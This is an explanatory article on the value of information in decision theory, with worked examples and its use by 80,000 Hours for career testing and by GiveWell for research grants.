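# The value of information in effective altruism and on LessWrong

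## What is the value of information, and how is it calculated?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person making it learns something first. Statisticians and decision analysts developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to judge whether a study is worth its price. It later became common in arguments within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good, and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. People in both communities cite it when they recommend trying out a career, paying for a pilot study, or thinking harder about ethics before giving money away.

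Information has value in this sense only if some possible answer would change what the person does. For example, someone might find a tick on their arm, remove it, and have no symptoms a month later. Blood tests for Lyme disease sometimes give false positives. If forgoing treatment would still be the better choice after a positive result, the test is worth nothing, because the person will do the same thing either way. The test might still satisfy curiosity or bring peace of mind, but those are separate benefits. Philosophers also study how evidence affects the accuracy of beliefs, apart from any choices that depend on them. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) distinguishes this "epistemic" value from the "pragmatic" value discussed here.

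To calculate it, suppose a person must choose one act from a list and can first run a study with several possible findings. For each finding, work out which act would then have the highest expected value (the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Average those best values over all the findings, again weighting by probability. Then subtract the expected value of the best act available now:

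VOI = Σₑ Pr(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here e ranges over the possible findings, a ranges over the acts, and U(a) is how well act a turns out. The result is the study's gross value, before subtracting the money and time it takes and the loss from delay. The study is worth running if the value is still positive after subtracting these.

### A bet on a doctored coin

In an example that circulated on LessWrong in 2011, a friend sticks a piece of gum to one face of a coin and offers you a bet. You pay $12 to play, and he pays you $24 if the coin lands gum down. If p is the chance that it lands gum down, your expected profit is 24p − 12 dollars, so the bet is good if p is above one half and bad if it is below. You don't know which way the gum biases the coin, so you treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). The average value of p is then one half, so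 your expected profit is zero.

Now the friend offers to flip the coin once, with no money at stake, before you decide. If it lands gum down, the probability density over p changes from flat to 2p, the average of p rises to 2/3, and playing is worth 24 × 2/3 − 12 = $4. If it lands gum up, the average falls to 1/3, playing is worth −$4, and you decline. Each result has a one-half chance, so the flip is worth ½ × $4 + ½ × $0 − $0 = $2.

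If someone could tell you p, you would play whenever it was above one half. Averaging 24p − 12 over those cases, and counting zero for the rest, gives $3. This is the value of perfect information about p, which is information that removes all uncertainty about it. The single flip is imperfect information because it shifts the probabilities without removing all uncertainty, and here it is worth two thirds as much. The value of perfect information is useful mainly as an upper limit, since no expert's information on a question can be worth more. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, express this as an inequality. If a study costs more than the limit, there is no need to model it.

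The maximum value of information depends on what you want to learn, though. Even if you knew p exactly, you wouldn't know how the next flip would land. Knowing that in advance would be worth $6, because half the time you would collect a sure $12 profit. If you know that the gum makes the coin land the same way every time, but not which way, one practice flip reveals both p and the next result, so it is worth the full $6. Information is generally more valuable when your beliefs cluster at opposite extremes than when they are spread smoothly over the middle.

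A common case is a choice between two options where the difference in value between them follows a bell curve. If the two look equally good, learning for certain which is better is worth about 0.4 standard deviations of that difference, because without that information you would choose wrong half the time, and the average gap is about 0.8 standard deviations. The information is worth only 0.08 standard deviations if one option leads by a full standard deviation, and less than 0.01 if it leads by two. If the standard deviation were $100,000, these values would be about $40,000, $8,300 and $850. With fatter tails than a bell curve's, the information would be worth more at large leads, since nearly all of its value there comes from the rare cases where the trailing option turns out to be better.

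### Howard's bidding problem

By 1959, Robert Schlaifer was measuring the value of information as an expected gain in money. In 1961, he and Howard Raiffa extended this to people who dislike risk by measuring the gain in expected utility instead. Ronald Howard later used the buying price, which is the most a person should pay for the information. These measures agree for someone indifferent to risk but can disagree for anyone else. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows this with two departments of one organisation that share the same moderate dislike of risk. One department chooses between nothing and an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For risk tolerances from $2,200 to $4,850, knowing the outcome of the first department's gamble in advance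 is worth more when measured by expected utility, but knowing the outcome of the second's is worth more when measured by buying price. The paper proves that only indifference to risk guarantees that the two measures agree across separate decisions. Anyone comparing research projects that inform different decisions should therefore first check that the figures are in the same unit.

Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* contains the classic worked problem. A company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. It doesn't know its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions, say), and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The two are independent.

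| What the company knows | Its best policy | Expected profit | Value of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Bid 1.25 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | Bid 1 plus half the cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The rival's bid | Bid just under it if it exceeds 0.5, the average cost | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Bid just under the rival whenever that covers the cost | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost. The last row shows that the two pieces of information together are worth 29/96, more than the 28/96 their separate values add up to. Learning its own cost is worth 1/96 to a company that knows nothing else and 2/96 to one that already knows the rival's bid, because the second company can then tell exactly which contracts it would win at a loss.

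Two pieces of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the friend with the gummed coin offers a second practice flip. If the first landed gum down, the bet is no worse than break-even whatever the second shows. If the first landed gum up, the bet is at best break-even. So two flips are worth the same $2 as one.

*Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives conditions under which resolving two independent risks together is worth more than the sum of resolving each alone, and points out that this should affect how risk managers divide a research budget. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) examines why the same pair of sources can reinforce each other for one person and duplicate each other for another. It splits the interaction into two opposing forces, and finds that the force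 towards duplication concentrates around beliefs at which two acts are tied, as they are in the $12 coin bet. The value of a research programme therefore can't be calculated simply by adding up the value of information for each open question.

### Why free information should never hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that it will affect the choice. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea back to Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics and to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The coin bet shows why the theorem holds. Each cell below is the expected profit from an act under one result, multiplied by that result's probability of one-half.

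| | Practice flip lands gum down | Practice flip lands gum up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | +$2 | −$2 | $0 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best act in each column | +$2 | $0 | +$2 |

Someone who decides before the flip must pick one row and take its total, while someone who waits can pick the best cell in each column. The best cells always add up to at least as much as the best row, because the person who waits can still choose the same row in every column. In general, the average of the best payoffs in each outcome is at least as high as the best average payoff from any single choice.

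The proof assumes little about how the information arrives. Skyrms explains that the person need only regard the coming change of mind as real learning, so that their credence today (the probability they assign to a claim) equals the average of the credences they expect to hold afterwards. They don't have to become certain of a definite fact. But the proof also makes assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the inquiry doesn't change the thing being investigated. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The person must also be certain that they will draw the right conclusion from the result and act on it, so the theorem guarantees nothing for someone who expects to panic at bad news or misread a noisy study.

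Other people are a more common source of trouble for the theorem, which assumes that the state of the world stays fixed while the person investigates. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* attributes the difficulty to competitors, who are part of the environment and may change their behaviour because somebody ran an experiment. *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a lecture from the summer school of the Society for Imprecise Probability (SIPTA), uses a two-player game in which both players prefer that one of them not learn a free fact if the other would know that she had learned it.

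Suppose that in a game of that kind, with made-up payoffs, Ann can choose a compromise that gives her and Bob 2 each, or gamble on one of two selfish options. The right one gives her 3 and Bob nothing, and the wrong one gives them both nothing. Without knowing which is right, she expects 1.5 from gambling, so she compromises, and Bob is happy to cooperate. If she learns which is right, she will choose it. Bob anticipates this and withdraws to a safe option that gives him 1 and leaves her at most 0.3. Ann ends up at least 1.7 worse off, even though the information was free. It would not have harmed her if she could have learned it in secret or committed herself to ignoring it.

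The theorem can also fail when nobody reacts to the information, if the information is correlated with the person's own future action. The standard case is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one that visibly holds $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside before choosing, with the warning that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. Whatever an evidential decision theorist sees inside, he will then take both boxes, because doing so gets him an extra $1,000. But taking both is evidence that the opaque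 box is empty, so he refuses to look. If the predictor is right 90% of the time (an invented figure), he values taking one box without looking at $900,000, and looking and then taking both at $101,000.

Causal decision theorists, who rank acts by their effects, take both boxes whether or not they peek, so peeking does them no harm. The importance of this exception therefore depends partly on an unsettled dispute about rational choice. It seems unlikely to matter for ordinary decisions about grants or jobs, where other people's reactions are the more important exception.

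### When a little information is worth nothing

Good's theorem shows that free information can't have negative value, but its value can be zero. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that the first small amount of information may be worth exactly zero. If the stake in the coin bet is $7 instead of $12, the expected profit is $5 before any practice flips. A practice flip that lands gum up lowers the expected winnings to $8, which is still more than $7, so you play regardless and the flip is worth nothing. Two gum-up flips in a row would lower them to $6, and you would decline. Two practice flips are therefore worth about 33 cents, and knowing p exactly is worth about $1.02. At this stake the two flips are worth more together than separately, whereas at a stake of $12 the second flip added no value to the first.

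The same act stays best across a range of beliefs, and evidence too weak to move anyone's beliefs out of that range has no value for the decision. A small pilot study can easily be too weak, especially if the credence it bears on is resilient, meaning that new evidence is expected to move it little.

Small studies can still be useful. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how one measures an "amount" of information and on who picks the information. If the amount is measured by how far beliefs move on average, and the decision-maker gets the most useful evidence of that amount, even the first small amount has positive value, with diminishing returns after it. If she gets the least useful evidence of the same amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless. In the $7 bet, a one-in-a-hundred chance of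 learning p outright is a small amount of information on average, yet it is worth about a cent, while a whole practice flip is worth nothing. I think someone designing a cheap study should therefore look for a test with at least a slim chance of a result strong enough to reverse the decision.

### The California site reviews

Two decision analysts, Kleinmuntz and Willis, studied anti-terrorism spending in California for the US Department of Homeland Security. The state has hundreds of critical sites, too many to review each in detail, so they asked terrorism experts to rate every site quickly. The experts rated the relative chance of an attack and the chance of its success on scales from 0 to 10, and the deaths and economic losses on logarithmic scales from 0 to 7. Disagreement among the experts showed how uncertain each rating was. The analysts then combined the ratings with existing data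 on the cost and effectiveness of protective measures, and estimated how much a detailed review of each site would add.

The worst attack in the ratings would have cost $6 billion, counting each life at $6 million, but the most valuable review of any site was worth only $1.1 million. A review would have changed nothing at sites where protection was clearly worth buying or clearly not. It could change the decision at borderline sites, but there protecting the site and leaving it alone are about equally good, so a wrong choice usually loses little.

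Kleinmuntz and Willis then considered a rule under which the department could not protect a site until it had reviewed it. The maximum value of a review rose to $840 million, although the department was no more uncertain than before. The formula subtracts the value of the best option available without the review, and the rule removed "protect the site" from those options. Most of the $840 million is therefore the value of the protection that the review makes possible. An agency stuck with such a rule should certainly pay for the review, but the figure doesn't measure how much the agency needs to learn, and changing the rule might be better. The rule does have some merit, because quick expert ratings are easier to manipulate than a full review. Detailed checks on a random sample of sites would help keep the experts honest.

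### How the idea spread on LessWrong

LessWrong's *Value of Information* tag page defines the concept as "how much answering a question allows a decision-maker to improve its decision." It collects posts dating back to 2009. Kaj Sotala's "5-second level case study: Value of information" and Vaniver's "Value of Information: Four Examples", both about the concept itself, appeared on the same day in November 2011. In May 2012, "Value of Information: 8 examples" by the writer Gwern applied the method to his own experiments with nootropics (substances taken to improve thinking) and similar questions.

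Self-experiments suit the method because the stakes are small and easy to list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone pays $100 a year for a supplement, thinks it 75% likely to work, and would value the benefit at $300 a year. Over five years, continuing to take it is worth 5 × ($225 − $100) = $625. With perfect information they would take it only if it worked, which is worth 0.75 × 5 × $200 = $750. A trial is therefore worth at most the difference, $125, so a blinded trial that takes twenty hours is probably not worth running.

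Luke Muehlhauser introduced a more ambitious version in August 2013 with a long post on *How to Measure Anything*, a book by the consultant Douglas Hubbard. Hubbard first spends a couple of days training his clients to give well-calibrated probabilities, so that things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. He then calculates the value of information for every important unknown in the decision. He reports that the variables a business measures most carefully tend to be the ones least worth measuring, while the valuable ones go unmeasured, often because nobody knew how to begin. Habit could explain some of this, and so could diminishing returns, since a firm that has measured something for years has little left to learn about it. Hubbard's evidence comes from organisations with decisions hard enough to justify hiring a consultant, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

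Hubbard would make the calculation a default for important decisions. The main reservation on LessWrong was that the formula needs a list of acts, a list of possible findings and a probability for each. Decision theorists call a problem specified this way a "small world". The coin bet is a small world, but choosing a career, another of the 2011 examples, is closer to a search, in which finding the options may be harder than picking among them. Someone starting such a search has little to put into the formula, which at that stage is mainly useful for deciding when to stop looking.

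## When is a career test or a research grant worth its cost?

Effective altruists often use the value of information to decide how long to explore before settling on a career, and whether to pay for a study before funding a charity. The same reasoning applies to both, though the sums differ enormously. A test or study is worth its cost if it is likely enough to change the decision and the change would bring a large enough gain for long enough.

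### 80,000 Hours' ladder of tests

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do a lot of good with their careers, is named after the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to the current edition of its career guide, argues that a 1% improvement in how you use that time would justify up to 800 hours of planning. That is roughly the break-even point, because someone who spent 800 hours planning would have 79,200 left, and using those 1% better is worth about the same as 80,000 ordinary hours.

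80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* tells readers to rank their options by personal fit, meaning how well they expect to do in a job compared with the typical person in it, and then to ask what information would most change the ranking. The most useful questions are often mundane, such as whether they would get the job or whether it would cover their student loans.

Next, readers test their options, starting with the quickest tests and revising the ranking after each. Reading about a job takes two to five hours, and a conversation with someone who does it takes about two. Talking to three more people and reading a book or two takes another 20 hours. Readers then try projects of one to four weeks, such as volunteering or applying for jobs, and finally an internship or a degree lasting 2 to 24 months. They stop when their best guess stops changing or when the time they set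 aside runs out. That time should be longer for a commitment like medical school than for a job they could easily leave.

People often skip the smaller tests. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), Todd describes an academic who had thought at length about taking a year-long sabbatical elsewhere but hadn't considered going there for a week.

Bye, in *How much career exploration is enough?*, suggests the same stopping rule because the trade-off between effort and the chance of changing your mind is so hard to calculate. But a ranking can hold steady either because there is nothing important left to learn or because the tests so far were too weak to reveal something important.

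### A choice between two paths

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is choosing between two paths. Path A is worth 10 a year. Path B is worth 20 a year with probability 0.3 and otherwise 4, so its expected value is 8.8 and A looks better. With a perfect test, the person would switch to B in the 30% of cases where B is worth 10 more, so the test is worth 3 a year.

Now suppose the test is right 80% of the time, whether A or B is better. The person then correctly switches to B in 24% of cases (0.3 × 0.8), for a gain of 10, and wrongly switches in 14% (0.7 × 0.2), for a loss of 6. The test is therefore worth 2.4 − 0.84 = 1.56 a year, about half as much as the perfect one. If the person would stay on A whatever the result, perhaps because their family can't move, any test is worth 0.

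A test that is right less than about 58% of the time is also worth nothing, because even an encouraging result would leave A ahead. Many real tests are close to that level. 80,000 Hours reports a 2022 reanalysis of research on hiring, in which later job performance correlated at 0.42 with structured interviews, 0.33 with short work samples, and 0.19 with unstructured interviews. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, these tests would correctly place people in the top or bottom half of performers about 64%, 61% and 56% of the time. At those accuracies, the structured interview would be worth about 0.4 a year in the example, the work sample about 0.2, and the unstructured interview nothing. This conversion is rough, and it may understate the tests' value to someone choosing between fields, since the studies covered people who had already applied for the job.

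The example also shows how the stopping rule can go wrong. If background reading is right 56% of the time, the person will stay on A whatever they read. They might then stop investigating, although a month's trial that was right 80% of the time would have been worth 1.56 a year. It is safer to ask whether any plausible result of the next test would change the ranking. The guide's advice to look for whatever might eliminate the top option is close to this.

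### Trying the job itself

80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* treats each job as a test too, and counts its "information value" alongside its immediate impact and the skills, connections and reputation it brings. This value is highest for a path that might be much better than your current best guess, that you are unsure about, and that you can learn about quickly. Corporate jobs often have little information value, because people who take one for the experience are usually already fairly certain that it isn't their best long-term path.

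The article's preferred strategy is to rank paths by how good they would be if they went unusually well, say in the best 10% of scenarios, and try the top one. If it isn't going well enough, you switch to the next. In the example, that means trying B first, although its average is lower. Suppose a year on B shows whether it is worth 20 or 4 a year, and the person has 30 working years left. On average, the trial loses 1.2 in the first year (10 − 8.8) and gains 3 in each of the other 29, or 87 in total.

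That calculation assumes the person can return to A. 80,000 Hours compares academia and some other careers to an elevator, because people who step off rarely get back on. Someone who fails at B might be stuck there at 4 a year, so the trial is worthwhile only if they have at least a 30% chance of getting back to A. The article therefore recommends having a backup plan, and being especially careful in fields where a beginner's mistakes could set back other people's work.

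How long to explore depends heavily on how much careers differ. 80,000 Hours argues that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others, so even a ten-year search for one would be worthwhile. That depends on the chance that the search succeeds. In a 40-year career, if the search years produce nothing else, ten years of looking for a path ten times as good is worthwhile if the chance of finding it is above about 4%. For a path only twice as good, the chance would have to be above about 33%. The case for a very long search therefore rests mostly on the claim that careers differ at least tenfold and on a realistic chance of getting into one of the exceptional paths.

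The article's more modest practical advice is to make exploration a top priority for 5–20% of a career, or two to eight years, if you plan to try several paths. This is well below the 37% from the "secretary problem", a mathematical puzzle about when to stop interviewing candidates, because the puzzle leaves out the drawbacks of searching and counts anything short of the best option as a failure. Planning to try several paths also delays commitment for years, so the article says that anyone who can already identify a high-upside path should usually try it right away.

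80,000 Hours also admitted in *Our mistakes*, in December 2017, that its guide had overemphasized skills and credentials that are useful in many careers. Some readers had gone into consulting or technology start-ups as a result, when most of them would have done better to enter a priority field directly or perhaps go to graduate school. Flexible skills keep options open, but that is useful mainly if you will learn something about those options before you have to choose. Several years in an unrelated job may teach you little about which path to take.

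People who are still undecided after a reasonable search should lose little by choosing either option, if the two are as close as they look. A randomised study by the economist Steven Levitt suggests that such options often differ more than they seem to. He let 22,500 people who couldn't decide on a big change in their lives settle it with a coin flip. Those who made an important change gained 2.2 points of happiness on a ten-point scale. 80,000 Hours expects a repeat of the study to find a smaller effect, but takes the result as some evidence that people stay too long in jobs they are unsure about.

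None of this solves the problem of finding the options, which was noted on LessWrong in 2011. There are hundreds or thousands of possible careers, and people don't know how to weigh income against stress, status and satisfaction. The suggestion on LessWrong was to use aptitude questionnaires to cut the list to between six and twenty careers, and only then ask which facts could change the choice. For example, someone who faints at the sight of blood needn't look up what surgeons earn, because the answer wouldn't change their choice.

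80,000 Hours is sceptical of questionnaires that match people to jobs by their interests, because such matches have a correlation of only 0.24 with job performance. It suggests considering a few "wildcards" from outside your normal experience instead. This seems a reasonable precaution, but the value-of-information formula can't be used to work out how many wildcards to try, because nobody can assign a payoff to a career they haven't thought of.

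### GiveWell's $2 million study

Research grants fit the formula better, because a funder can usually list the programmes it might support. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to them, rates each programme in multiples of "cash". A programme rated 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers to very poor households. *How does research affect philanthropy?*, a set of slides by Brown, a GiveWell programme officer, gives a simple example of how GiveWell values a study. The table expresses the good done in dollars of cash transfers and uses the 4% discount rate from GiveWell's model of a later trial.

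| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Funding that a positive result would move | $10 million a year for 10 years |
| Value of the programme it would otherwise support | 10x |
| Value of the programme after a positive result | 11x |
| Extra good per year after a positive result | $10 million × 1 = $10 million |
| Multiplied by the 30% chance of a positive result | $3 million a year |
| Ten years of this, discounted at 4% a year | About $24.3 million |
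| Divided by the study's $2 million cost | About 12x |

The $2 million would do $20 million of good in a 10x programme, so the study does about $4.3 million more good. If the chance of a positive result is 20%, the study falls to about 8x and GiveWell should fund the 10x programme instead. The break-even chance is just under 25%. The study also falls below 10x if the new funding would last seven years instead of ten, or if the programme being studied turns out to be 10.8x instead of 11x. Few people could reliably tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance for a one-off trial, so such a small estimated advantage is weak support for the study.

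The example counts only the benefit of good news. GiveWell's model of a trial of eyeglasses distribution, run by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, also counts the benefit of bad news. GiveWell was to pay $3.8 million of the trial's $4.8 million cost. It already rated the programme at about 13x. In its central scenario, where other opportunities are worth 10x, it estimated a 70% chance that it would fund the programme without a trial. A finding that the programme was worth 11x would raise its funding by about $10 million a year, while a finding of 9x would reduce it by $24 million a year. Across all its scenarios, GiveWell attributed 70% of the trial's value to the chance of moving money away from the programme.

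The model valued the trial at 14x. GiveWell then subtracted 20% for the risk of a misleading result and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid for the trial, and added 20% for its influence on other funders, which left 13x. However, the spreadsheet uses the 70% chance of funding the programme anyway twice, once to calculate how much money a result would move and once in the probability of moving it. If it belongs in only one of them, good and bad news contribute equally and the central scenario rises from 15x to about 29x, a bigger change than all three adjustments make together.

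### Trials that changed what GiveWell funded

New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums when they bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell (2018) estimated that evaluating New Incentives and another charity was worth about 7x to 11x, when it expected most additional money for its top charities to do about 5x. The New Incentives trial, supported by a $4 million grant, covered 167 clinics and found that the payments raised uptake of the measles vaccine by 14 percentage points, the tuberculosis vaccine (BCG) by 16, and the combined "penta" vaccine by 21. The effect on the share of children fully vaccinated was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess.

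GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that GiveWell has directed more than $120 million to New Incentives since 2020. The programme grew from about 70,000 children in three states in 2020 to about 1.5 million in nine states in 2023. GiveWell rated the programme at about 11x when it made the first of these grants, and now rates it at about 22x in the original three states.

No Lean Season offered poor rural households in Bangladesh small loans so that someone could travel to find work in the hungry months before harvest. By early 2017, the foundation Good Ventures had granted the programme's parent organisation $250,000 to investigate and expand promising programmes, and about $2.7 million more to scale up No Lean Season (GiveWell 2017). GiveWell then put $250,000 towards a trial across 110 branches of the microfinance organisation that made the loans. In earlier trials, the loans had raised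 migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. The new trial found no effect in 2017 and a 12-point increase in 2018. GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness fell by about half, to below its funding threshold. Brown thinks that without the trial, GiveWell would have given the programme about $5 million a year.

These two cases show that trials can redirect far more money than they cost, but not how often they do, since Brown presents them as examples of research that changed funding. A better test would compare GiveWell's predictions for all its research grants with what happened afterwards.

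Some research affects many grants at once. In 2019 GiveWell valued preventing the death of a child under five at 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. A survey of people similar to those its grants help gave values of 143 or 318, depending on the method, and in 2020 GiveWell raised its own value to 100. This changed how every life-saving programme compared with cash, so multiples of cash from before and after 2020 are not directly comparable. A model of one programme's funding would therefore miss much of the survey's value.

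GiveWell now does much more of this work. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) puts GiveWell's spending on new randomised trials at around $10 million a year. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* counts 18 grants in 2025, totalling about $39 million, made specifically to improve later funding decisions. Recent projects include three variations on cash transfers, a household survey in six Indian cities to find out who eats iron-fortified flour, and a large trial in Nigeria of door-to-door delivery of a treatment for dehydration. In the Nigerian trial, 3,000 distributors reached about 80% of households with young children, and GiveWell is considering whether to fund the programme at scale.

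Forecasts can provide information much more cheaply than trials. GiveWell's *Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect of Water Chlorination* (2025) explains an April 2025 grant of $200,808 to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute planned to ask about 95 people, from water-quality experts to forecasters with strong track records, how much a hypothetical trial of chlorination in Nigeria would reduce deaths among children under five. A 2022 meta-analysis had found that water treatment reduced such deaths by 28–30%. GiveWell's own analysis of five chlorination trials found a statistically insignificant reduction of 14%, and its best guess after adjustments is 6–11%. GiveWell had already directed about $120 million to chlorination.

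If the forecasts could move as much money as the $2 million study in Brown's example, they would need only a 2.5% chance of doing so to be worth their cost. GiveWell gave a 40% chance that the pooled expert forecasts would differ from its best guess by at least 20%, and a 20% chance that they would differ by at least 50%. But a different estimate changes funding only if GiveWell believes it and chlorination is close enough to the funding threshold. GiveWell worried that experts might not explain their reasoning well enough for it to know how much weight to give their forecasts. It also wanted to learn whether forecasting is a good way to get outside criticism, which could be useful for other grants.

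### How much should GiveWell spend on research?

In 2022, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao estimated the most that would be worth spending on research into GiveWell's top charities, both for all five together and for each one alone. They replaced the single numbers in GiveWell's models with probability distributions and drew thousands of possible values for each charity. Giving all the money to the best charity in each draw did about 0.069 units of good per dollar on average, where a unit is doubling one person's consumption for a year. Giving everything to the charity with the best average did 0.061. They concluded that perfect information about all five charities would justify spending at most 11.3% of the budget.

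| Charity | Units of good per dollar (95% range) | Most worth spending on perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 0.061 (0.047–0.082) | 0.75% of budget |
| New Incentives | 0.052 (0.014–0.117) | 10.3% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 0.038 (0.023–0.062) | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 0.032 (0.020–0.045) | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 0.004 (0.002–0.007) | 0% |

Nearly all the value of further research comes from studying New Incentives, because it has a good chance of being better than the leader. GiveDirectly, which runs cash transfers, could be twice as good as expected and still come last. GiveWell later raised its estimate for New Incentives, which is consistent with this, but the increase came from a changed model as well as new data, and estimates for other charities may have changed too.

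Commenters on the EA Forum doubted that "budget" was the right word. GiveWell's operating expenses were about $11 million a year, and 11.3% of that is only $1.2 million. One commenter suggested instead using the money GiveWell expects to influence. At $500 million a year for ten years, the limit would be about $550 million, or $55 million a year. The commenter also noted that the estimate seems to assume that all the money goes to the single best charity.

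Nolan and colleagues recommend spending only about a tenth of the limit, since real research never removes all uncertainty. This rule, which they took from the consultant Douglas Hubbard, is also open to doubt. It may be a sensible default, but it doesn't follow from the theory. The 80% accurate career test was worth about half as much as a perfect one, and a single practice flip of the gummed coin was worth two thirds as much as perfect information, while a weak study can be worth nothing.

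GiveWell spends more than the rule would allow, which is a tenth of $55 million, or $5.5 million a year. Its information grants came to $39 million in 2025, and Brown puts research and evaluation at 10–20% of the funding GiveWell directs. This doesn't show that GiveWell spends too much, because much of its research concerns programmes outside the top five. When Nolan and colleagues added one new charity, the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, perfect information about it alone was worth up to 17% of the budget, although that figure rests on a rough three-day analysis. They also say that when distributions with very long tails looked wrong, they "fixed" them. Since extreme outcomes can account for much of the value of information, the true limit may be higher than 11.3%.

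### When "info value" becomes an excuse

The organisers of almost any project learn something from it, so "info value" is an easy defence for a project with little else to recommend it. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* rightly argues that a disappointing result can be useful, because the money can then go to something better. But the result is only useful in this way if it can improve a later decision. In the article's example, trying the coffee at all five nearby shops makes sense if you will buy one every day for a year, but probably not if you are in town for a weekend conference.

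One safeguard is to write down beforehand what you would do in response to each possible result. For the New Incentives trial, GiveWell published a plan for how it would use the findings to update its cost-effectiveness estimate, and later added the factors that would make it trust the results more or less. The organisers of a small project could write a similar plan in a few lines, listing the results that would lead them to expand, change or stop it.

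It also helps to calculate how much the information would have to be worth. Suppose a funder with a 10x threshold considers a $50,000 pilot whose direct benefits are only 4x. For the pilot to meet the threshold, its information must do as much good as $300,000 of cash transfers. A 10% chance of moving $3 million from a 10x programme to an 11x one would be just enough. If the organisers and the funder would go ahead with the full programme whatever the pilot showed, the information is worth nothing and the pilot remains a 4x project.

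## How much is it worth to learn which causes or moral views are right?

The same calculation applies to bigger questions than which of two charities is better, such as which problems most deserve money and which moral views are correct. Much more depends on the answers, but studies that could supply them are harder to find.

### Askell's case for the less tested option

In *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) argues that if two charities look equally good, a donor should choose the one with less evidence behind it, although most donors would choose the other. She reasons that credences about a less tested option are less resilient, meaning new evidence would change them more, so a donor can learn more by trying it.

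She explains resilience with two coins. Nobody has ever flipped the first, which might be biased either way. The second has landed heads about half the time in a million flips. The chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both. After five heads in a row, that chance rises to about 86% for the first coin (if every bias was equally likely at the start) and hardly changes for the second.

Her main example concerns two equally likely diseases that doctors can't tell apart. Drug A adds ten years of life for patients with the first disease and does nothing for the second, and Drug B does the reverse. Each costs $100, adds five years on average, and has been tested in many trials. Drug C also costs $100 and works equally well against both diseases, but it has had only one trial. A doctor thinks C is equally likely to add two years or ten, an average of six, so she prescribes C.

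A $5,000 trial would show how many years Drug C adds. If it adds ten, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If it adds only two, she switches to A or B, and each later patient gains three years. The trial is therefore worth 1.5 expected years per future patient. Spending the $5,000 on Drug C instead would treat 50 people and add 300 expected years, so the trial breaks even at 200 future patients (300 divided by 1.5). The transcript of the talk puts the break-even point at 2,000 patients, but by its own figures the trial would then do ten times as much good as spending the money on treatment.

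The argument applies only when a decision recurs, there is a real alternative, and someone is willing to switch to it. A trial can be worthless even when an estimate has low resilience. If Drug C might add either 5.5 or 6.5 years, it would beat A and B in both cases, so the trial wouldn't change the choice. The donor's money also has to produce evidence, and paying for another 50 prescriptions of Drug C provides little unless someone records how long the patients live.

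Equal expected value is also a hard condition to meet. Askell quotes a 2016 complaint by GiveWell that expected value calculations seem to reward wild guesses. Someone who guesses that $1,000 of medical research could save two lives would apparently have to fund the research rather than ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child. But a sceptic would discount that guess heavily before comparing the two options. Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, accepts that a sceptic may need substantial positive evidence before an intervention looks much better than doing nothing. Her argument favours only untested projects that still look competitive after the discount.

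### Comparing whole causes

Askell asks whether information might be a cause area of its own within effective altruism. Effective altruists are very unsure which causes are best, and they expect to keep using what they learn for generations. She also thought in 2017 that a young movement could still learn a lot with few resources.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation supports cause A, where each dollar does 10 units of good. Cause B has a 20% chance of doing 30 units per dollar and otherwise does 2, so its average is 7.6. Perfect information about B would add an average of 4 units per dollar, and the foundation could spend up to 29% of its budget on it. Nolan and colleagues put the equivalent limit for GiveWell's five top charities at 11.3%. If causes differ more than charities that do similar work, the limit for cause prioritisation could well be higher. This is a good argument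 for more cause prioritisation, since one finding could redirect a whole budget for many years.

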